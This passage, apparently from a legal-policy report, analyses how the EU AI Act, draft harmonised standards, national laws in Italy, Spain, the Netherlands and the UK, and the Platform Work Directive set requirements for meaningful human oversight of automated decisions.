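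The last two criteria create problems for standards on human oversight. A tester can measure a program's accuracy twice on the same data and get the same result, but an overseer who finds eight planted errors in one test may find only five in the next. And if the Commission applies the criterion on resources strictly, a standard can require a credit-scoring program to show the reasons for each score, but cannot require the bank to give its loan officers enough time to read them. Workload would then remain a matter for the bank under Article 26.

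If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard benefits from the presumption of conformity only after this publication. Member states and the European Parliament can still object formally, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

The quality management standard shows how long the later steps can take. Its enquiry ran from October 2025 to January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. In June, iTeh Standards' *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) listed it as EN 18286, without the "pr" that marks a draft. At the same pace, the human oversight standard could be ready in spring 2027. The Commission would still have to assess it, and companies would have to adapt their products before the first high-risk duties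 apply on 2 December 2027.

### If there is no standard in time

A provider must comply with Article 14 whether or not a standard exists. Without a standard, the company that sells a ranking program has to work out for itself what effective oversight requires, document its reasons and accept the risk that an authority will disagree.

The lack of a standard also limits how providers of biometric systems can show compliance. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, they may assess their own compliance only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise, an independent body must assess it.

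That substitute is called common specifications, which are technical rules the European Commission may adopt itself if, for example, the standards are late or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. They also create a presumption of conformity. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications at that stage but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It preferred to fill the gap with guidance.

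Guidance can be changed more quickly than standards, but following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity. In May 2026, the Commission was still planning the most relevant guidelines, those on the obligations for high-risk systems.

### The draft on human oversight

Human oversight did not have its own standard at first. An early project record from the Serbian standards institute, ISS, lists it with logging and transparency in Part 1 of a "trustworthiness framework". In February 2026 the German engineering association VDE still expected Part 1 to cover human oversight (*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems*, 2026), and the Spanish agency's guide refers to the same part. By March, ISS (2026) had recorded a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. When the drafts went to public enquiry, Part 1 covered only logging and Part 3 only human oversight.

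The British standards body, BSI, published Part 3 (prEN 18229-3) for comment on 30 July (BSI, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), and its German counterpart, DIN, did so on 7 August. The German enquiry closed on 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* still listed the text as a draft in mid-November, and no result appears to have been published yet.

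The draft contains requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The free contents list, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes several subjects that the AI Act leaves open.

| What the AI Act provides | What the draft covers |
|---|---|
| No definition of human oversight | Terms related to human oversight |
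| No reaction time | A "reaction timeframe", as part of risk management |
| Nothing on overseers' workload | "Overload and conflict" |
| Awareness of automation bias | Awareness of automation bias and testing for it |
| Providers may leave some measures to the deployer | Conditions for doing so, and limits on the remaining risk |
| Two people separately confirm a biometric match | Reviewers' independence and competence |

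The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. The right choice depends largely on how much time there is to act. If the software controlling a hospital drug pump starts to fail, a nurse may have two minutes to respond, so an alert could prevent harm but a weekly review would come too late. A weekly review might suit a program that sorts applications for a training course, because staff can still correct a mistake before the course starts.

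All three kinds of measure are corrective in Baum and Laux's terms, as is most of Article 14. Remote biometric identification is again the exception. The draft has a clause on technically preventing "unreviewed identification outputs", which suggests that the software should withhold a match until people have checked it. This would be safer than a written instruction, which a busy security guard can ignore.

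The provision on testing for automation bias could be the most useful addition, since the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that warnings do little to reduce it. However, the draft covers awareness and testing together in less than a page, compared with about two pages for biometric identification. A short clause can be strict, but it needs to specify how many people a provider should test, on which cases, and what result counts as a failure.

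Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, such as a bank's split-second fraud filter. The clause could help the filter's supplier choose other safeguards, but a broad reading of "infeasible" would also let a provider avoid an intervention function just because it is expensive.

Annex ZA matches the draft with the provisions of the AI Act that it aims to cover. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this kind of annex as the element that links a standard to the presumption of conformity. A provider that follows every clause of Part 3 would still have to prove separately that its data and accuracy meet the Act, because Part 3 does not cover those requirements.

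### The international guidance, ISO/IEC 42105

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC are preparing their own text on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. According to ISS's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), it gives all types of organisations guidance on "human control and monitoring of AI systems" throughout a system's life. It therefore addresses, for example, a hospital that uses diagnostic software as well as the company that supplies it, whereas the European draft is mainly for the supplier.

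The international text contains advice but no requirements, so an organisation may follow it on some points and not on others. Following it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, though a provider could use the text to explain why it chose a particular measure.

National bodies began voting on the draft on 24 November 2025, and DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) gave the comment deadline as 16 February 2026. In June the British catalogue still listed it as a draft (BSI's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025)), and there is no sign that ISO has published the final version since.

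European and international standards bodies try not to duplicate work. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, ISO often takes the lead on technical questions, and CEN adopts the result or builds on it. Smith gives the example of logging, where an international standard describes how to log and Part 1 of the European framework connects it to the Act. This model fits human oversight less well, because a text that gives only guidance cannot supply the requirements providers must meet.

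International standards may also have a different purpose from EU law. The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI within an organisation, as a way to meet the AI Act's quality management duty. It found that the two texts differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the aims of their management systems.

### What a standard may decide

In Ho-Dac and Martinez's view, the legislature decides whether people must oversee a system and how strong that duty is, while standards describe how to fulfil it. The AI Act, for example, requires that a recruiter can override a ranking. A standard can specify that the override button must be easy to find, that the program must carry out the command, and that an alert must appear when the rankings change abruptly.

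The legislature's choice is political because a society may want a person to decide about asylum or child custody even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Ho-Dac and Martinez accept that such a rule can look irrational if judged only by efficiency, but they consider it legitimate because a democratic legislature adopted it on the basis of shared values, which a committee of technical experts has no mandate to do.

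They support this with the Court of Justice's case law on essential elements. In case C-355/10 (2012), the European Parliament challenged a Council decision on patrols at the EU's sea borders. The Council had adopted it under a power in an existing law, without the full legislative procedure. Its rules let border guards stop people and seize ships, and could interfere seriously with fundamental rights. The Court annulled the decision because only the EU legislature may adopt the essential rules on a subject, including those that require political choices.

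The case was about a public institution that adopted binding rules, so Ho-Dac and Martinez apply it to standards only by analogy. Companies' freedom to ignore a standard weakens the analogy only to the extent that they have workable alternatives. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis (Gornet, 2025), notes that harmonised standards often become mandatory in practice. If almost every provider follows a standard and every inspector uses it, the choices written into it affect people much as a law does. The Court's reasoning then applies with more force to a private body than to the Council, which consists of ministers from elected governments.

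The strength of a duty is not always clearly separate from the means of fulfilling it. Ho-Dac and Martinez suggest that a standard could include a method for finding the right level of human involvement. The method compares how often the person and the machine make right and wrong decisions, and weighs the benefits and harms of those decisions. Suppose that, in 100 welfare cases, software wrongly stops two payments and wrongly approves two, while a caseworker wrongly stops one and wrongly approves five. If all mistakes count equally, the software does better, with four mistakes against six. If wrongly stopping a payment counts five times as much as wrongly approving one, the caseworker does better, with a weighted total of 10 against 12.

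The weight of five is a political choice, even though the calculation is technical. By fixing this number in a standard, its drafters would in effect decide whether the benefits office needs a caseworker. Ho-Dac and Martinez propose that the method take fundamental rights into account, which makes the choice of weights even more sensitive. Their own principles imply that the legislature should set the weights and the standard should set out how to calculate the result.

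They limit the role of standards more strictly in investigations after a serious incident, where the public interest in finding the cause can conflict with the provider's trade secrets. A standard may describe a procedure for keeping certain information confidential, but only the legislature or a court may decide which interest prevails.

### When a standard becomes part of EU law

Two judgments of the Court of Justice place harmonised standards between private documents and law. In *James Elliott* (C-613/14, 2016), a builder sued the supplier of stone containing a mineral that swelled and cracked a building in Dublin. The Irish court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard for such stone. The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. It noted that the Commission initiates,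 manages and monitors the drafting of these standards.

If the standard on human oversight reaches that stage, a national court could therefore ask the Court of Justice what "overload" means in it. The European Ombudsman inferred from the judgment that the Commission must subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring" and check that a standard meets the legal requirements before publishing its reference.

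The second judgment, *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), concerned public access to harmonised standards. Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for several of these standards, mainly on toy safety, and the Commission refused because of the standards bodies' copyright. The Court of Justice ruled for the organisations. It held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing standards that form part of the law, because people must be able to know the law.

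The ruling helps people read a standard but not influence it. According to the European Commission, the Court's reasoning does not extend to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because these have no legal effect until the standard's reference appears in the Official Journal. The Commission adds that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. An organisation for rejected job applicants could get the finished oversight standard free of charge, but only after the experts had settled the text. Its main chance to influence the text is the public enquiry. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft, although BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* offers an online option to read it and comment.

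### The dispute over who writes the rules

Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and to have consultants disclose their clients. On the committee's online platform, the only affiliation shown is the national body that appointed each expert. A code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about who took part and who they work for. The public therefore could not find out whether an expert who proposed a looser rule on reaction times had an employer that would profit from it.

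The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee's experts. It has no official statistics, and this figure comes from a questionnaire that does not show whether some of the independents have paying clients in the industry. The EU does fund groups that represent other interests, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC for their work on standards in all fields.

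A count of experts does not measure their influence, which also depends on their resources. Gornet interviewed members of JTC 21 and found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money to take part. A large software company can send people to two meetings on the same afternoon, while a trade union's only expert may have to choose between them.

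Gornet also analysed 436 charters on AI ethics and concluded that standards bodies avoid difficult choices about values by keeping their texts general, so the standards repeat the charters' language without turning it into something a company can apply. She expected that the trustworthiness framework, which now includes the draft on human oversight, might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements.

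A passage in ELOT's *prEN 18286*, the draft on quality management, supports Gornet. It describes fundamental rights as universal legal guarantees and refers readers to the EU Charter, but this does not tell a software company what to change in its product. The draft on human oversight, which appeared more than a year after Gornet finished her thesis, seems more concrete because it refers to reaction times and tests for automation bias, terms the charters do not usually use. But its clauses on intervention, headed "Disregard", "Override" and "Reverse", take their terms directly from Article 14.

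Gornet's criticism and the complaint about democracy are hard to answer together. A standard that requires only that overseers detect errors reliably leaves each provider to decide what is reliable enough. But if a private committee sets a threshold, such as catching 80% of planted errors, it also decides how many wrongly refused loans are acceptable. Gornet proposes standards for particular uses, with requirements that fit the technology and the setting. These would be more precise, but someone would still have to choose the percentage. It would be better for the legislature or the Commission to set such thresholds for the most serious uses, and for the standard to describe the test.

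The Commission defends the present system mainly by pointing to the need for expertise. Turning a legal duty into a technical specification requires people who build AI systems, and most of them work for companies. The Commission's own expert groups exclude people with a conflict of interest, and the same rule in JTC 21 would exclude AI providers. This is a good argument for letting companies take part but a weak one for secrecy, since an expert's knowledge does not depend on whether the public knows her employer. The Commission also mentions the effect of disclosure on the standards bodies' business model, but these bodies earn money by selling standards, which does not require concealing affiliations.

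The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who cannot force the Commission to act, acknowledged that its reply of 12 February 2026 had clarified several points but wrote that important issues remained. On 27 November she called for more openness from the organisations that develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

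Standards can also be used where the AI Act does not apply. Ho-Dac and Martinez value an internationally agreed definition of human oversight because developers and users anywhere could adopt it, whatever their national law. A Brazilian company could then design one stop function for customers in São Paulo and Lisbon. For people in countries without a law on AI, a voluntary standard may be the only text that describes how someone should supervise the systems that affect them. However, countries would have to agree on the definition, and because they want different things from oversight, its wording is more likely to be general.

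## National laws and guidance: Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

The European standard on human oversight is still a draft, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027. In the meantime, Italy has passed its own law on AI, and authorities in Spain and the Netherlands have published guidance. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but has since replaced Article 22 entirely.

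### What the AI Act leaves to member states

Member states choose the authorities that enforce the AI Act. Each needs at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market, and at least one notifying authority, which designates the independent bodies that assess some systems before they reach the market. Spain set up a new agency, AESIA, while Italy gave the work to its existing agencies for digital services and cybersecurity.

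States also set penalties, up to the Act's maximum fines, and decide to what extent public authorities can be fined. A ministry that let an untrained official oversee its benefits software could therefore pay a large fine in one country and nothing in another.

Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows member states to give workers more protection than the Act does when employers use AI, by law or through collective agreements. A state could, for example, require a manager to review every automated shift plan. It is less certain that the article covers job applicants, because it mentions only workers and applicants do not yet work for the employer.

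States also remain free to regulate matters outside the Act's scope, such as defence, national security and software too simple to count as AI.

Any further national oversight duty may conflict with the Act's full harmonisation. According to the Act's preamble, states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". If Spain required every recruitment program to have a second confirmation screen, a company could not sell the same program in Madrid and Lisbon, which is the kind of obstacle the Act is meant to remove.

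Rules for the people who use a system are harder to classify. A state that requires judges to decide cases themselves is regulating its courts but also restricting the use of AI. A company that sells software for analysing court cases could object that the Act classifies such software as high-risk and permits it under conditions. The state could reply that, according to the preamble, AI may support judges but should not replace them. If a court found that the national rule conflicted with the Act, it would have to set the rule aside.

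### Italy: decisions reserved to people

Law 132 of 23 September 2025 took effect on 10 October 2025. Bokszczanin-Gołaś (2026), in *Italian Law No. 132/2025 as the First National Implementation Act*, describes it as the first national law to implement the AI Act. It reserves certain decisions to people in four fields:

- **Courts (Article 15).** AI may support administration and logistics. Only the judge may interpret and apply the law, assess the facts and adopt measures, as Orrick's *Italy's Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025) explains.
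- **Health care (Article 7).** AI may support prevention, diagnosis and the choice of treatment, but the decision always rests with the medical professional.
- **Public administration (Article 14).** AI may speed up procedures and improve services, but a person takes the decision and is responsible for it.
- **Professions (Article 13).** AI may do supporting work for lawyers, accountants and similar professionals. The intellectual work remains theirs, and they must tell clients that they use AI, according to Baker Botts' *Italy's AI Law*.

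Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, these rules have no exceptions for consent or contract. They specify who decides, but not how carefully that person must examine the case. An official who signs 80 AI-drafted refusals in an afternoon is responsible for all of them, but Article 14 of the Italian law does not expressly require her to open the files. The Italian courts' older case law is more demanding on this point, because it requires a human contribution that can control, validate or refute the result.

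Italy had to notify the European Commission of the bill, because member states must announce planned technical rules that could obstruct trade. In a detailed opinion of November 2024, the Commission objected to provisions that overlapped with the AI Act or restricted AI more than the Act does. It also pointed out that authorities supervising AI in policing, border control and the courts must be as independent as data protection authorities, but Italy had chosen two government agencies.

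Italy kept the two agencies, but Parliament added a provision to address the other objection. Article 3(5) states that the law creates no obligations beyond the European ones, according to *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale*, a notice from a local bar association, Ordine Avvocati Sondrio. *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) likewise describes the law as merely complementing what the Act delegates to member states.

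This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the law. A lawyer who uses a low-risk research program must tell her client that she used it, although the AI Act contains no such duty. Italy can defend this as a rule about professional conduct rather than AI systems. A court that disagreed could rely on Article 3(5) to interpret the duty narrowly.

### Spain: a guide for providers and deployers

AESIA's guide to Article 14 of the AI Act came out of a pilot project in which companies, technical advisers and prospective authorities worked together. AESIA revised it in December 2025.

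The guide divides the work between two companies, the provider and the deployer. The provider builds an interface that both technical and non-technical staff can understand, and supplies instructions for governing the system. The deployer adapts those instructions to its organisation, trains its staff and tests what they have learned. The deployer also decides how much autonomy to give the system, and the provider must build the mechanisms this requires. The system should record what it proposed and what the person finally did, so that an inspector can see how often the two differed.

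To counter automation bias, AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs. In its example, software proposes an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official must notice the error, mark it and enter the right amount. The deployer uses this mode before launch and in training, and analyses how people respond. Experiments support this measure more strongly than they support written warnings, because it shows whether a particular official can catch an error.

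For high-risk systems, AESIA generally recommends a human in the loop who validates each action, even if there are many. It advises against relying on a person who can only reverse actions afterwards, because the harm may be difficult to undo. This goes further than Article 14, which requires individual confirmation only for remote biometric identification.

The recommendation suits the aid program because a family can wait a day for a decision. It suits AESIA's other example, an insulin pump, only because in that example a doctor approves each dose before the patient takes it. A doctor could not approve every change made by a pump that adjusted itself every few minutes, and AESIA acknowledges that individual approval is often impossible at high volumes.

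The guide is not binding, but AESIA will help enforce the AI Act in Spain, so a company that ignores the advice should be able to explain why. AESIA planned to update the guide as standards developed and once the EU had amended the Act.

### The Netherlands: four factors that make intervention meaningful

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has issued guidance on when human intervention is meaningful enough to keep a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. It published the final version on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The AP's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), names four factors: people, technology and design, process, and governance. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), explains them in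 detail.

Reviewers should be able to consider facts that the algorithm does not know. In one example, software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. Reviewers also need to understand roughly how the algorithm reaches its results. If no one person has both this understanding and the necessary professional expertise, several people can share the task.

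**Technology and design.** How a screen presents information can influence the reviewer. A red risk score suggests guilt before anyone has opened the file, and people tend to hold on to what they see first. To keep reviews from becoming routine, an organisation can mix in randomly chosen cases that the algorithm did not select, or have reviewers decide some cases without it.

Reviewers need enough time, and daily targets can leave them with too little. The authority sets no minimum because the time needed depends on the decision. Reviewers must also feel free to disagree. The authority cites a study of Polish job centres, where staff rarely corrected the algorithm because they feared punishment. A handbook had warned them that the system recorded every change.

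**Governance.** The organisation remains responsible and must not shift that responsibility to the individual reviewer. It should test the process with reviewers before launch and track how often they reject the algorithm's results. It can also occasionally introduce misleading data to see whether reviewers notice. The authority warns that monitoring can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the algorithm, so the organisation has to explain why it monitors them.

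The authority did not intend these factors as a checklist, and an organisation can do well on one and badly on another, so it remains hard to predict when intervention is no longer meaningful. But the guidance turns the vague question of whether a reviewer had real influence into narrower ones that an inspector can investigate, such as how many files she handles a day and what happens to her after she overrides the system.

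The authority already uses the guidance in its supervision. It cited the guidance in a letter to the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) about software that selects people for checks. In its response, the Belastingdienst listed three concerns the authority had raised. One was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst could not yet prove that it did.

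### The United Kingdom: a right to challenge the decision

On 5 February 2026 the United Kingdom replaced Article 22 of its GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* (2026) describes this change and a related reform as the UK's most significant divergence from the EU GDPR since Brexit.

Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts the test from the regulators' 2018 guidelines into statute. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

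The larger change is that an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make a solely automated decision. It needs a lawful basis, as for any use of personal data, and must provide four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to comment on it, human intervention on request and a way to contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection authority, describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

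Two restrictions remain. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data, require explicit consent or a legal basis with a substantial public interest. Organisations also may not automate a decision if they rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of approved public-interest purposes for which they need not weigh the effect on the person.

The British rules set different thresholds for different bodies. Police forces may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision therefore falls outside the rule if a human had such an opportunity, even if nobody used it. Such formal involvement would not be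 enough under the general test.

Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful, if both Houses of Parliament approve. They could use this power to rule out token checks or to accept checks that a court would have considered inadequate.

Under the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the person involved must meet much the same criteria as in the 2018 guidelines. They must do so for every decision before it takes effect, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Helping to design the system does not count either, because designers do their work long before there is an application to decide. Organisations should record how the person was involved.

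The draft narrows the rule in one respect, because the ICO does not treat the automatic application of a simple rule set by a human as a decision by the system. By contrast, the EU regulators' 2018 guidelines gave speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as an example of automated decisions. A British employer could therefore argue that software does not make a decision when it rejects every applicant without a driving licence.

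The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). It is meant to inform a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. That would give British guidance more legal weight than the Spanish or Dutch documents have.

### One rejected applicant in four countries

Suppose a private logistics company uses AI to rank 600 applicants for a planning job. The program marks one applicant, Daniel, "red" because it does not recognise the title of his previous post, although he did the same work for nine years. The recruiter was trained to look at every application. After reading the "green" ones, she has 20 minutes left for the 400 red ones, and she rejects them all.

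Such cases seem to be common. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* (2026) and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. The chapter *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them thought their software only supported decisions. The employers volunteered, and the ICO did not audit them, so these findings do not show how widespread the practice is. The chapter includes a case very similar to Daniel's, in which a manager glances at red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even if the manager properly examines the green candidates.

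The Dutch authority's factors lead to the same conclusion, because three seconds per file is too short to find the missing information. All four countries would therefore probably agree that a machine rejected Daniel, but the consequences differ by country.

| Country | If the recruiter only glances at his file | What national law or guidance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Unlawful unless a GDPR exception applies | Law 132 does not reserve private hiring decisions to people |
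| Spain | Unlawful unless a GDPR exception applies | Non-binding advice to have a person validate each result and to test recruiters |
| Netherlands | Unlawful unless a GDPR exception applies | Factors that the authority can use to examine the recruiter's work |
| United Kingdom | Normally lawful if the company provides the safeguards | Draft guidance requiring meaningful involvement for every candidate, or else the safeguards |

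In the three EU countries, the company would probably rely on the exception for contracts. Under the 2018 guidelines, a company may use automated shortlisting when it receives tens of thousands of applications, but with 600 it is harder to argue that automation is necessary. If no exception applies, all 400 rejections are unlawful, whether or not anyone complains. In the United Kingdom, the rejections stand unless the applicants challenge them. The company would have to tell Daniel about the automated decision, and he could then explain his previous job and ask a person to reconsider.

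If Daniel applies to a town council in Italy instead, Article 14 of Law 132 requires a person to take the decision, even if he consents to an automated one. The Spanish guide could help him most before he applies, because a test with deliberately misranked candidates might reveal that the recruiter does not read red applications. The guide gives him no right to invoke afterwards.

If the recruiter instead examines Daniel's file properly but still misjudges his experience, neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor the British rules entitle him to a second review. A British employer can therefore choose between examining every candidate's file before deciding and offering a review afterwards. The later review may be better for Daniel because he can correct the mistake himself, but only if he learns of it and has time to object.

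### The case for and against national detail

The main argument for national rules is that people supervise AI within institutions that differ from country to country. Italy can decide which tasks its judges must perform personally because it already regulates their work, and the Dutch authority can apply its experience with Dutch agencies. National rules can also protect people sooner. Law 132 has applied to Italian hospitals and public authorities since October 2025, more than two years before Article 14 of the AI Act will apply to them.

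Guidance can also cover workload, which the European standard may have to leave out. For example, the Dutch authority can ask how many files a recruiter handles.

The main argument against national guidance is fragmentation. AESIA uses "human on the loop" for someone who reverses actions afterwards, while the EU's expert group meant someone who monitors a running system. AESIA also wants providers to restrict the forced-error mode to test environments, because it could cause real errors in live use, whereas the Dutch authority suggests repeated tests during normal operation. An employer active in both Spain and the Netherlands could run these tests with fictitious applicants, whom a wrong rejection cannot harm, but it first has to notice that the guidance differs. Reading each new text also costs money, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) includes this familiarisation cost for each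 organisation. A chain with a legal department can absorb it more easily than a firm with 30 employees.

These costs matter most for requirements on the product itself. It is impractical for a software company to build a different override function for each country, but employers already have to organise their recruiters' working day locally. It therefore makes sense to set design requirements at EU level and leave member states more room to regulate staffing, training and workload. At present, the AI Act expressly allows this only for rules that protect workers.

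## Platform work: one oversight duty set at international, EU and national level

Ride-hailing and delivery companies manage people largely through software that assigns jobs, sets pay and can block accounts. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Since 2021, national, EU and international lawmakers have borrowed from each other in regulating this software. Spain and Italy required companies to disclose how it works, the EU added human oversight duties, and in June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted weaker rules intended to apply worldwide.

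### Spain and Italy start with information

In 2020 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that couriers for the delivery app Glovo were employees. Spain's 2021 Rider Law, as EUobserver notes, confirmed this status for food couriers and set rules on algorithmic transparency. Those rules apply to any company with a works council, not only delivery apps. The company must tell the council the parameters and rules behind any algorithm that affects working conditions or access to a job. If the council learns that late deliveries lower a courier's ranking, it can bargain over this, but the law does not entitle the courier to have a person reconsider the ranking.

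Enforcement was slow. According to Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers, but how will platforms react?*, a delivery company had made only cosmetic changes a year after the law took effect, and the authorities had not enforced any penalty against it. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that Spain is now seeking about €450 million in contributions and fines from Glovo.

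Italy's rules of August 2022 required employers to inform individual workers as well as their representatives about automated systems, including how the employer controls and corrects automated decisions. In 2023 Italy narrowed this duty to fully automated systems, so employers could avoid it by involving a manager. Neither country's rules required a human to make any decision.

Spain adopted its law before the European Commission proposed an EU directive in December 2021, and Italy adopted its rules afterwards. Spain's law may therefore have influenced the proposal, and Italy may have borrowed from the proposal.

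### What the EU directive requires

The Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*) covers decisions that software makes or supports, whether or not the software counts as AI. Its human oversight rules also protect self-employed people, with one exception for the right to a review.

Under Article 10, platforms must oversee their systems and, at least every two years, evaluate with workers' representatives how individual decisions affect people. This can reveal problems that a review of single cases would miss. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when the reason was illness or a strike. An employee checking one rider's file would have found an accurate record of a missed shift, but comparing strikers with other riders could have revealed the discrimination. If an evaluation finds that decisions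 created a high risk of discrimination or violated someone's rights, the platform must prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or ending its use.

Platforms also need enough staff for effective oversight. These people must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override automated decisions, and must be protected from dismissal or discipline for doing it.

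Under Article 10(5), only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or end someone's account or contract, or take an equally harmful decision. According to the preamble, restricting an account means placing any limit on a person's ability to work through it, so even a short automatic block appears to be unlawful.

Article 11 adds a right to an explanation of the decision and a contact person to discuss it with. If the platform blocks an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The person can request a review and must receive a substantiated written reply within two weeks. The article is headed "Human review", but its text does not expressly require a human to carry out the review.

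| Point | Platform Work Directive | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Decisions that software takes or supports | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | High-risk AI systems |
| Who may block an account | Only a human | Software, under an exception for contract, law or consent | Not specified |
| Staff | Enough for effective oversight, with authority to override and protection from dismissal | Someone able to intervene on request | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support |
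| Evaluation | At least every two years, with workers' representatives | Not specified | The deployer monitors the system |
| Review for the person affected | Written reply within two weeks | Human intervention, normally within a month under the GDPR's general time limit | None |

The ban on automated blocking is the clearest advance on Article 22 of the GDPR, because a platform cannot avoid it by arguing that automation is necessary for the contract or that the driver agreed. The preamble expresses doubt that platform workers can consent freely, since they may lose their work if they refuse.

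The directive is also stricter than Article 26 of the AI Act, which does not expressly require a deployer's oversight to be effective, or expressly protect overseers from the kind of punishment that staff in Polish job centres feared.

The AI Act is stricter on design, because the directive's oversight rules do not cover how the provider builds the software or mention automation bias. A platform could employ many reviewers and still give them a screen that shows only a red warning.

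The directive does not define when a human being has taken a decision. The better reading is that a quick click is not enough, because Article 10(5) would otherwise permit the token involvement that regulators already reject under the GDPR. A platform could still argue the opposite, because the directive requires overseers and contact persons to have competence and authority but does not expressly require this of the employee who blocks an account. The regulators that enforce the GDPR will also enforce the directive's rules on automated systems as far as those rules concern data protection, with fines up to the GDPR's higher maximum.

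### Four countries met the deadline

Member states had to bring the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four missed it. Haász (2026) names the four in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and about ten other states had completed consultations or published work plans. Spain is not among the four, although its Rider Law came before the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries without a published draft, including Germany and Denmark.

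The directive sets a minimum, so national laws may protect people better. For example, a parliament could define a human decision as one taken by someone who has examined the facts and heard the worker. That definition would settle the main uncertainty in Article 10(5) before a case reached the courts.

German food delivery shows why copying the directive word for word may not be enough. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes a call by the Bundesrat, the chamber representing Germany's states, for delivery platforms to employ their riders directly. At present, a subcontractor may employ a rider whose access to work depends on the platform's app. If the app locks the rider out, each company can say the other is responsible. The directive requires EU member states to give such riders the same protection as others, but lets each member state decide how to divide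 responsibility.

A state that is late in implementing the Platform Work Directive may be fined. Simet and Bacciarelli note that the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers. Drivers gain little from such fines, and they generally cannot invoke the Platform Work Directive against a private platform. A driver who lost income because of the state's delay could try to claim damages from the state.

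### The International Labour Organization's convention

The ILO is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards. On 12 June 2026 its annual conference adopted a convention on platform work by 406 votes to 8. The United States voted against it, according to *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, a summary by the law firm Littler.

An ILO recommendation of 2006 said that whether someone is an employee should depend primarily on the facts of the work, not on what the contract calls the relationship. The EU directive adopted this test in similar words, as did the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), also known as Convention No. 193.

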